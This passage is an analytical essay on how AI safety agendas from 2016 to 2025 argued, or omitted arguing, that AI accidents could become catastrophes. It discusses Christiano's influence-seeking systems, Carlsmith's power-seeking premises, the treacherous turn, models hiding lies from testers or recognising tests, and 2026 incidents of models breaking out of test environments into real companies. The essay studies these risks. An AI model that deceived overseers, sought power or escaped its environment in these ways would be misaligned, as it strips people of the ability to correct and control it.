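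Their discussion of side effects goes furthest. Netflix released its customers' viewing records for a public competition to improve its recommendations, and a customer sued over the loss of privacy. Companies also train facial recognition on millions of people's faces and pay workers badly to label disturbing images. A company may know about such harms and accept them because they fall on other people, whereas the owner of the robot in the 2016 example also owned the vase it knocked over. Harms that a company knowingly accepts aren't accidents in the 2016 sense.

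So the 2016 paper is neutral about capability but not about whose intentions count. Amodei and his co-authors could reply that they deliberately left privacy, fairness and economic harm to other researchers, and Amodei told Baum that he was interested in fairness. That division of labour is reasonable for one paper, but it becomes a problem if people treat the paper's five problems as a complete list of what can go wrong.

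Raji and Dobbe also wanted researchers to study ordinary engineering mistakes, such as those teams make when they build, connect and maintain a system. The break-ins of 2026 support their view, since Anthropic's models reached real companies through both a misunderstanding with a testing partner and the models' own reckless behavior.

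## The premises needed to get from an accident to a catastrophe

The break-ins of 2026 did limited harm, and so has every other accident with an AI system so far. For an accident of this kind to end in an existential catastrophe, roughly five more things have to be true:

1. AI systems become capable enough to matter to the whole world.
2. People give them great power, or the systems acquire it.
3. People don't notice the failures, or notice and can't stop them.
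4. Many systems fail together, or a system fails strategically, when people are least able to respond.
5. Humanity never recovers.

A program that runs a country's power grid might learn to score well by hiding overloads. It is skilled at engineering and controls the switches, so it meets the first two conditions on a national scale. If engineers find the hidden overloads within a week, they replace the program and the danger ends. If they don't, the country has a terrible blackout. Its neighbours can still help unless they run copies of the same program and lose power in the same heat wave, which would be a correlated failure. In a strategic failure, the program would keep the power on for years and act against its operators only once nobody remembered how to run the grid by hand. Even then, people might rebuild, as they have after wars, in which case the disaster would not be existential.

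The table shows how the texts of 2015–2017 treated each step.

| Step | Amodei and colleagues | Other texts of the period |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters globally | Implied: AI will take on more important roles in society | Steinhardt asserted it, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated it as a possibility |
| AI has great power | Asserted that people are giving AI more autonomy, but almost nothing on AI seeking power | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark: a system may have a reason to stop people from switching it off |
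| Correction fails | Hinted at | Steinhardt: abilities may change too fast for trial and error |
| Failures are correlated or strategic | Hinted at, on a small scale | Taylor and colleagues at MIRI: a system may hide a fault in its objective |
| Humanity never recovers | Omitted | The Asilomar principles mention existential risks without arguing for them |

The 2016 paper hints at these premises mostly in its technical passages. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for its *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions can affect its surroundings. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and a key to the door would give it more. They wanted to limit an agent's influence because an influential agent can easily cause side effects, such as spilling a bucket of water among sensitive electronics. They did not make the later argument that agents with many different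 goals would seek influence. They came closer to it when they noted that an agent whose reward depends on a person could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

### Bostrom's discontinuity and its critics

Bostrom's book had an argument for most of these steps. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that it relied heavily on a discontinuity. Tom Adamczewski wrote the essay while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's own institute in Oxford. By his account, the book needs a sudden jump to support three claims:

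- One AI system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.
- There is likely to be a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and betrays people once it is strong.
- People can't solve the problem by trial and error.

A jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage partly because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its closest rival. If capability doubles every year, its system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every week, the lead is 26 doublings, and its system is about 67 million times as capable. Real capability doesn't lie on a single scale, but the example shows how very fast progress could make an ordinary commercial lead overwhelming.

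A treacherous turn is also harder to imagine with gradual progress, because weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail.

Adamczewski found that several prominent people had since dropped the premise that AI progress would be discontinuous. Christiano and Katja Grace still thought the danger came from AI systems with the wrong goals, but they argued that human values could lose importance even if progress was gradual. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly destroys what people value. According to Adamczewski, these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and the risks from misuse, war and competition were rarely existential in scale. He asked people to explain which argument motivated them, partly to avoid misunderstandings with sceptics.

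Readers who commented on his summary weren't convinced that gradual progress makes people safe. One pointed out that a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas humans could lose influence because of the gap between AI systems and themselves. The same reader thought people might see early that a system's goals were slightly wrong, find this hard to fix, and keep using the system because it was good enough. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents that countries argue about bitterly, with some banning the research and others speeding it up. A third suspected that many people who cite a discontinuity consider it less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for, as in the insurance argument.

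Adamczewski credited many of his ideas to Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at the institute. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) had already argued for measured scepticism. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) later interviewed him at length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* about the "brain in a box", the picture of one enormously capable system arriving in a world with nothing else like it. Garfinkel thought that if progress was gradual and the problem was real, people should notice it well before it became catastrophic, and would probably stop building systems that kept failing in the same horrible way.

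Garfinkel also examined two claims that often appear in arguments for AI risk: instrumental convergence and the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He accepted both as people usually state them, but thought they fell far short of establishing a high risk. The possibility of a highly intelligent system that wants to cover the world in paper clips does not establish how likely engineers are to build one.

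80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that broadcast the interview, introduced Garfinkel as a supporter of more work on AI safety. He still felt that the worry had some merit. In one version of it, which closely resembles the reasoning of the 2016 agenda, AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will have far more power and responsibility, and the harm from the same problems should grow accordingly. He wasn't sure that anyone could turn this intuition into a rigorous argument.

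In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wondered why the criticism had taken so long. A 2018 post by Christiano against a sudden takeoff had changed many minds, yet Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. A reply to his talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, suggests one possible answer, which is that the field had no good critics. Sceptics in machine learning such as Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't think them worth the time to rebut. The neutral agendas may have contributed to this by letting machine learning researchers support safety work without examining the argument for catastrophe.

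According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), the researcher Richard Ngo also suggested in 2019 that the arguments had drifted, though he later changed some of his views. In 2020 Ngo wrote his own account of the risk, including what he called the second species argument: humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so building something more intelligent than humans may put humanity in the chimpanzees' position. Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, finds this kind of argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they train.

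Outsiders have some cause for suspicion when people keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it. Carlsmith acknowledges some drift, but says that for him and many people he knows, the basic worry remained that very capable agents with the wrong goals might have reasons to take power from humans. If he is right, the discontinuity was one way to fill in the details of that argument, and the question is whether anyone has found a better one.

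### Christiano's two ways to fail

Christiano (2019), one of the 2016 paper's six authors, made the first well-known attempt. *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe in which no single system surprises its makers and takes over the world. He thought fast progress would make things worse, but said he would be scared even if people had several years.

In the first half, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but helps far less with goals they can't. For example, a police force can use AI to reduce complaints. At first it may do this by reducing crime, but later the easiest way is to suppress complaints and give people a false sense of security. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes too complicated for them to do this alone, so they use AI to choose measures too, and judge it by something else they can measure. There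 may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

This is reward hacking on the scale of a whole society. It requires AI systems to have great power, which people give them voluntarily. It also requires correction to fail, which happens because the correctors have the same problem as the systems they correct. No system has to plan a betrayal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the change would be hard to reverse. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who have taken over almost all the world's work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

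The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because performing well gets people to rely on it. If trainers reward systems that seem nice, an influence-seeking system has a reason to seem nice.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow range of goals match what the designers intended. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

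Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, which would make conditions more unusual, and other systems would then fail because those conditions were unlike their training. This is the distributional shift described in the 2016 paper, spreading from system to system. People can normally clear up after an accident and start again, but here the influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. He added that people who are good at catching small failures may never see the medium-sized ones that would frighten them into acting.

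The essay covers all five steps without a date or a sudden jump. But it tells a story and doesn't argue that each step is likely, and some of its endings are ambiguous. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems in the first half had much worse purposes than corporate shareholders. In a comment, Wei Dai listed several other ways that AI could go badly and worried that readers would remember the vivid story and forget the others.

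### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote out the whole argument as premises and assigned a probability to each. The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. They don't have to be superintelligent. AlphaGo isn't an APS system because it models nothing beyond the Go board.

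Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
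| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that the numbers were unstable. Using low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, without a new breakdown by premise. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled and keeps the other estimates unchanged gets about 10% from the table.

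Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, though he later thought it should be nearer 4%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that Carlsmith treated the chance that all six premises are true as roughly the chance of this kind of catastrophe. That figure is a lower limit, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith agrees, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

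Carlsmith argues that power-seeking is what separates an accident from a catastrophe. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. Without power-seeking, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a problem before it became existential.

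Carlsmith and Christiano therefore seem to disagree about whether ordinary reward hacking could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the first half of Christiano's essay, correction fails because society has become too complicated for people to understand, and influence-seeking comes later. Carlsmith's doubt seems reasonable for a single system, such as the program that runs the power grid. It is weaker for a whole economy, where a country that corrects the problem puts itself at a disadvantage and its competitors may not do the same. Christiano's essay describes this breakdown of correction but does not show that it is likely.

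Carlsmith doesn't need a discontinuity. He distinguishes progress that is fast from progress that breaks with earlier trends, from progress that leaves one group far ahead, and from progress that AI itself drives. He thinks any of these could make things worse, but assumes none of them. He then has to answer Garfinkel's point that gradual progress would give people warning, and he offers three reasons why warnings may not be enough:

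- People may see a problem and still not know how to solve it.
- More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains.
- Some companies or countries may go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is small or because they fear falling behind.

His analogy is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it by the late 1960s, but emissions kept growing.

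The second reason also weakens the link Adamczewski found between the treacherous turn and a sudden jump. A system that understands why power would be useful probably also understands what happens to systems caught seeking it. So even if systems' abilities improve slowly, the period in which they try to seize power clumsily may be short or may never occur.

Carlsmith's examples of early warnings include AI systems that break out of closed environments and get unauthorised access to resources. The incidents of 2026 fit that description, though Anthropic found no aim beyond completing the exercise. The incidents are better evidence that correction can fail than that systems seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists another precondition for the argument: some systems must know whether they are in training or in real use. Models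 that reason about whether they are in a test already meet part of this precondition.

### Philosophers on power-seeking

Philosophers have focused on the step from misbehaviour to power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians and AI-generated images have spread misinformation. They call these outcomes tragic but not catastrophic, and think AI would probably need much more power to cause a catastrophe.

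Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI could get power. A system could be far more capable than people at tasks that bring power. Software is easy to copy, so there could be a huge number of moderately capable systems that cooperate. Or people could hand power over, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Only the first way needs anything like superintelligence. The intelligence explosion is a separate argument in their account, and it would give one reason to expect such extreme ability.

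Bales and colleagues are more critical of the claim that AI would *want* power. Instrumental convergence concerns a wide variety of possible goals, but whether future systems seek power depends on the goals they actually have. Training, human intentions and technical limits will all narrow the range. A system that wants to prove theorems has a reason to acquire money because it could use it to rent computers, but a system that wants only to finish today's translation may have no use for money. Bales and colleagues argue that if there are strong reasons to think the goals of future systems will be more or less arbitrary, people who believe this should state those reasons more clearly.

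They apply the same standard to critics. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, got some negative results about instrumental convergence by assuming that an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, an assumption that is no more realistic. Peter Salib has argued that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control its successor's goals. MIRI studied much the same difficulty as Vingean reflection, and here it counts against an intelligence explosion.

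Some steps are harder to defend without superintelligence. In a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, a group of philosophers considers whether humanity could deter AI systems from attacking, roughly as nuclear powers deter each other. They answer that deterrence needs opponents of comparable strength, so it starts to fail when one side is vastly more powerful. People might be able to deter an AI about as capable as a government. So an argument for permanent loss of control can do without a date or a sudden jump in capability more easily than it can do without a claim about how capable AI will eventually be.

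Bales and colleagues see little agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, and advise readers to judge the arguments by their plausibility rather than by whether they prove anything. By that standard, later writers have done a fair job of filling in the steps that the 2016 agenda left out.

### Did the agendas borrow their stakes?

This history suggests a serious charge against the neutral agendas, which is that they drew on the importance of preventing a catastrophe without arguing that accidents could lead to one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that reward hacking is real. Its introduction mentions concerns about the long-term effects of powerful AI and cites Bostrom, and the paper later says that this kind of research is likely to be "robustly useful" against a broad variety of risks, both short-term and long-term. A reader could easily conclude that work on cleaning robots helps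 to protect humanity from extinction, although nobody has argued for the five steps in between.

The charge is weakest against the paper's conclusion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for research on accidents, which matter well before they become existential. In Carlsmith's table, the chance that AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage is 14%, nearly three times the chance of an existential catastrophe, because it needs two fewer premises. The paper also argued that even small accidents could make people justifiably lose trust in automated systems. The missing premises are needed only to argue that this research deserves a much larger budget than ordinary product safety, or that a person should choose it over work on pandemics.

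There is little sign that readers inferred too much. The press coverage Amodei remembered was calm, and AI researchers' typical estimate of an extremely bad outcome didn't rise in later surveys. Readers can also infer too little from a restrained text. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *What failure looks like*, complained that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled people into thinking his scenarios involved no robot armies taking control. He pointed to a Vox article that described the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Readers who missed the catastrophe in that essay were unlikely to infer one from a paper about a cleaning robot.

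Some of the authors believed more than they wrote, though the evidence doesn't show that they secretly thought disaster was likely. Steinhardt had published his doubts about humanity's future influence a year earlier, and Amodei spoke of a tail risk a year later. Christiano set out his scenarios in 2019 and said that none of the concerns in them were new. But that doesn't establish what he thought in 2016, when he guessed that things would probably turn out fine. The views of the other three co-authors are less clear.

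Defenders of the paper can also argue that a team trying to hide its interest in catastrophe would hardly have been so open about its connections, or have mentioned larger accidents. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as a separate community that studies the long-term implications of AI, and said they themselves focused on practical problems in modern machine learning. They thanked Daniel Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for discussions, and disclosed that a Future of Life Institute grant had supported Christiano. They also admitted that larger accidents were "more difficult to gauge".

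These are good replies to an accusation of concealment, but the division of labour is a flawed defence of the argument, because it works only if the other group has done its part and the two parts fit together. In 2016 the detailed case for catastrophe was Bostrom's, and if Adamczewski read him correctly, it depended on a discontinuity. The 2016 paper doesn't assume a discontinuity, and its method of learning from weak systems works best without one. Anyone who expected gradual progress and wanted to know why accidents might end in catastrophe had to wait three years for Christiano's story and five for Carlsmith's premises. The admission that larger accidents are hard to gauge doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns how likely they are, not how they would happen.

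The charge applies differently to the other agendas. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote far more about loss of control, and they used an "if" to make clear which assumption readers had to accept or reject. The FLI letter was too vague to rely on any particular stakes.

### The complaint that softening misdirects research

MIRI's researchers had the opposite objection. Muehlhauser had worried that a practical framing would attract work on the wrong problems, and his colleagues expected trial and error to produce only solutions that *appear* to work.

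If a catastrophe requires systems that gain power and avoid correction, the most important questions are whether a system has hidden goals, whether it deceives its overseers and whether it lets people switch it off. The 2016 paper has no heading for any of these.

The difference matters when developers train a system by penalising it for lying. Carlsmith points out that this may teach the system not to lie, or only not to tell lies that people would detect. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in 1,000 answers and testers catch 60 of them. After training, it tells 42 lies and testers catch two. The measured rate has fallen by 97%, but the true rate has fallen by only 58%. A company that sells a chatbot might reasonably be pleased with this result, but someone who worries about strategic failure would notice that the testers can't detect 40 of the 42 remaining lies.

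Others blame the research field as a whole for avoiding the subject. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Haggstrom recalls a Swedish professor of computer science who accused him of taking his arguments from science fiction. Haggstrom answered that academic computer scientists had for decades been far less willing than Hollywood to ask where AI might be heading, and that the professor and his colleagues were to blame. These researchers can more easily keep avoiding the question if they read in an agenda that they needn't discuss extreme scenarios.

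The complaint is right about the list but less convincing about the list's effects. Hidden goals and deception were hard to study in 2016, when no system was capable of either, and MIRI's mathematics offered no way to observe them. The restrained agenda also did not stop its authors from moving on. Christiano, who helped write it, later gave an account of influence-seeking that depends on details of how machine learning systems train. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers who started with side effects or reward hacking went on to study deception.

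At least one of the five problems, scalable oversight, is also central to the catastrophic case. In 2025, Carlsmith wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knew was either to get lucky or to have AI systems short of superintelligence solve the problem. The second option requires people to judge work they may not fully understand, from systems that may be faulty themselves. This is a much harder version of the problem that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot that has to treat sweet wrappers differently from stray phones.

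## Later research agendas that state their assumptions about capability

Carlsmith's premises supplied assumptions that the 2016 paper had left to others. From 2020 on, several research agendas stated how capable AI might become and what the research was meant to prevent. This gives readers more to disagree with, but it also shows them why an agenda includes one project rather than another.

### Agendas about human extinction

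Andrew Critch, who had objected in 2016 to a try-it-and-see approach to superintelligent machines, was one of the first to state such assumptions in a research agenda. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They gave four possible reasons. One, for which they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was that most work that might help to prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, and researchers explain the work in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. Critch and Krueger did not object to this, since shared problems make it easier to collaborate.

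Like Amodei and his co-authors, Critch and Krueger wanted to be concrete, but they specified an outcome to avoid, human extinction, rather than a system to study. They argued that extinction is easier to define than "global catastrophe" and that nearly everyone agrees it matters.

ARCHES makes modest assumptions about capability. It calls the timeline unknown and argues that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human level. Its main concept is *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop it. A large number of narrow programs that run mines, factories and power stations could in principle meet this definition, even if none of them could hold a conversation. ARCHES can therefore discuss extinction without assuming superintelligence, whereas the 2016 paper had left out both.

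The choice of outcome affected which research directions ARCHES included. Only 12 of the 29 concern a single person or group delegating to a single AI system, as the owner of the cleaning robot does. The other 17 involve several groups of people, several AI systems or both, because Critch and Krueger thought humanity could lose control through many systems interacting. They also warned that a safety method that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

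Being open about their assumptions narrowed their audience. They wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, not for the sceptics whom Amodei hoped to win over in 2016. They said their primary goal wasn't to argue that the risk was likely.

Dan Hendrycks's work changed in a similar way. In 2021, he put little emphasis on extinction in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". A year later, he and Mantas Mazeika published "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", a guide to discussing existential risk openly. It starts from the possibility that AI systems will become more powerful than people, without predicting when, and lists eight speculative hazards, including deception, weaponisation and power-seeking.

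This premise led them to a stricter test of what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model better at everything also brings dangerous systems closer, so Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted research that improves safety *relative to* general capability. Someone who only wants fewer accidents with present products has no reason to object to a safer model that is also much more capable. Hendrycks later worked on *Safetywashing*, which measured how many safety benchmarks fail this test.

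### Anthropic's "Core Views"

Amodei and Olah, listed first on *Concrete Problems*, later helped found Anthropic. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) took a position on most of what the 2016 paper had left open. It said that AI systems might equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

Anthropic's main evidence for continued rapid AI progress was that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and that more computing power predictably produced better models. In 2019, logical reasoning and handling several kinds of data, such as text and images, had seemed like obstacles that might stop progress. By 2023, Anthropic thought models had overcome both. It considered its overall picture more likely than not, but admitted that its own work on AI might have biased it. For readers who weren't convinced, it used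 the insurance argument and said that nobody could confidently dismiss the possibility of rapid progress.

Anthropic was much less sure how hard it would be to make such systems safe, and described three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient.
- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
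- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

It chose a portfolio of research that would be useful in more than one scenario. Part of the work is to find out which scenario is real. This is difficult because the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

The assumptions also led Anthropic to work on the largest models available. It argued that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This argument is much harder to agree with than the argument that people can study the same failures in a cleaning robot, because somebody has to build the large models first. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A researcher who liked the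 2016 paper could reasonably think that Anthropic was making the problem worse.

Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. However, stating a premise doesn't bind anyone to act on it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the company's scaling policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

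How hard alignment would be was still an open question in late 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. These opinions are consistent, since models at this stage would behave well in the optimistic scenario and might also behave well in the pessimistic one.

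### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, contains the most explicit list of assumptions. It sets out five beliefs about how AI will develop, with the evidence for each and the research that follows from it. Its 30 authors include Allan Dafoe, who wrote a reply to Etzioni with Russell in 2016.

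| Assumption | Research choice |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using present methods, in which systems learn from large amounts of data and computing power | Improve the feedback that systems learn from, and look for situations where their training fails |
| AI won't stop improving when it matches the best humans | Use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer methods that a company could apply at short notice |
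| AI that automates research might speed up its own development | Use AI to speed up safety research as well |
| General ability won't jump far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort | Test safety methods on each generation of systems, and leave superintelligence for later |

To support the first assumption, Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. They also say that if present methods stopped producing progress, much of their research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would disappear too. If completely new methods replaced the present ones, they would have to rethink their whole approach. An agenda that makes no assumptions about how AI will develop can't include this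 kind of warning.

Their evidence that there is no human ceiling includes chess, where the best program's rating implies that it would score 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. They looked for a principled reason why AI in general would stop at human level and didn't find one. The second research choice follows fairly directly, because people can't reliably grade work they don't understand. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Someone who would never have found the error in a long proof may recognise it once the other copy points to the line. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors had called a related problem scalable oversight, but in their example the owner of a cleaning robot knew what a clean office looked like and only lacked the time to check.

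On timelines, Shah and colleagues quote both of the failed predictions that people used against each other in 2015 and 2016: Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy and Herbert Simon's optimism about AI. They conclude that a wide range of dates is plausible and plan for the early ones. A company that prepares for 2030 and has to wait until 2050 wastes some effort, but a company that prepares for 2050 has no plan if advanced AI arrives in 2030. Planning for early dates gives slower work less priority, so although they think agent foundations, the mathematical research MIRI used to do, is worth funding, it isn't part of their main approach.

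#### Acceleration

Behind the fourth assumption is a model from the economics of growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Then

*dA*/*dt* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The pattern of growth depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate, as with the machine that doubles its successor's speed when each design is also twice as hard as the last. If *r* is above 1, growth keeps getting faster, and Good's intelligence explosion follows. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls.

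The best data come from computer chess, for which Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software their median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. So the data are not enough to tell whether there would be an explosion. The model also leaves out the need for experiments, which makes growth look too fast, and the purchase of new computers, which makes it look too slow. Shah and colleagues claim only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for, which the evidence supports.

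#### Continuity

Their fifth assumption is the most important and the most disputed. It allows for sudden improvements, provided they are moderate in size, rare, and limited to a narrow skill. In the research on sudden gains, they found only a few tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, such as a set of mathematical word problems that GPT-3 learned to solve. Even that step involved more than ten times as much computing power.

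If the assumption holds, researchers can find the flaws in a safety method as systems improve, and don't need a method that works on arbitrarily capable AI. *Concrete Problems* had relied on much the same idea without stating it. A commentator called the assumption "scary as all hell" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*.

Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to computing power and research effort, not to time, which is a good reason to worry. Suppose automated researchers multiply total research effort a hundredfold within a year. AI could then change more in that year than in the previous ten, and its progress would still count as continuous. The people overseeing it would have little more time to react than if its progress had been discontinuous.

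Shah and colleagues reply that AI would speed up safety research too, so a lot of safety work would still get done for each step in capability. But this requires trustworthy AI systems to do the work, and Shah and colleagues admit that a system with the wrong goals could sabotage it. The continuity assumption is therefore much less reassuring if the fourth assumption is true.

#### What the paper leaves out

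Shah and colleagues consider only *severe harm*, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity, though they leave society to decide the exact threshold. They picture systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and put off addressing risks specific to superintelligence.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also sets aside mistakes, in which a system does harm without knowing it. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The paper expects ordinary testing to deal with most such cases, and considers mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. The robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) that puts a wet mop in a socket would be out of scope, but scalable oversight and distributional shift, which that paper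 also covers, are still central.

The boundary is less clear for the 2026 break-ins, in which models mistook real targets for simulated ones although they seemed able to tell the difference. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of what a system knows, so they might well call this misalignment.

Readers simplify even carefully worded assumptions about timelines, and a paper can avoid this by giving no date. Shah and colleagues wrote that very capable AI by 2030 was plausible and that they were highly uncertain. Google (2025) announced the paper by saying that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". The newsletter Import AI (2025) then ran the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", though it also praised the company for being honest about misalignment.

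### Documents that still seek broad agreement

Other groups continued to avoid choosing between forecasts. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from leading American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Russell and Tegmark, who had written the 2015 research priorities with Dewey, helped write it.

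The participants didn't need to agree about superintelligence, because they looked for research that rivals would benefit from sharing. Aircraft manufacturers compete but exchange safety information, since a crash hurts the whole industry. Shared benefit is a good basis for cooperation between companies or countries that distrust each other, but it is less useful for deciding what to do first. DeepMind's assumptions gave its researchers reasons to put some subjects aside, and a group without such assumptions has few grounds for leaving anything out.

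More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 30 countries and international organisations backed. They wrote that by 2030 AI progress could slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They didn't choose among these possibilities or recommend particular policies. The report is neutral, like the FLI letter of 2015, but it is more informative because a minister can see from it what the experts disagree about and prepare for each case.

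### A book and a petition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, but they decline to say when. They say some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are hard. For example, an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

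Like much of the mainstream work of 2015–2017, Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes no claims about timelines, but its position is not moderate. Its premises also leave little room for a research programme. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody is close to being able to make superintelligence safe, and they want an international halt instead of more experiments. They probably claim more than the case for a halt needs, because readers who think the risk is much lower might support a halt and still find the book unconvincing.

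Some advocates had moved far by October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

| | 2015 open letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | The main subject |
| Dates | None | Notes that companies aim to build it in the coming decade |
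| Dangers | "Potential pitfalls" | Several, including loss of control and human extinction |
| Request | More research | A prohibition |

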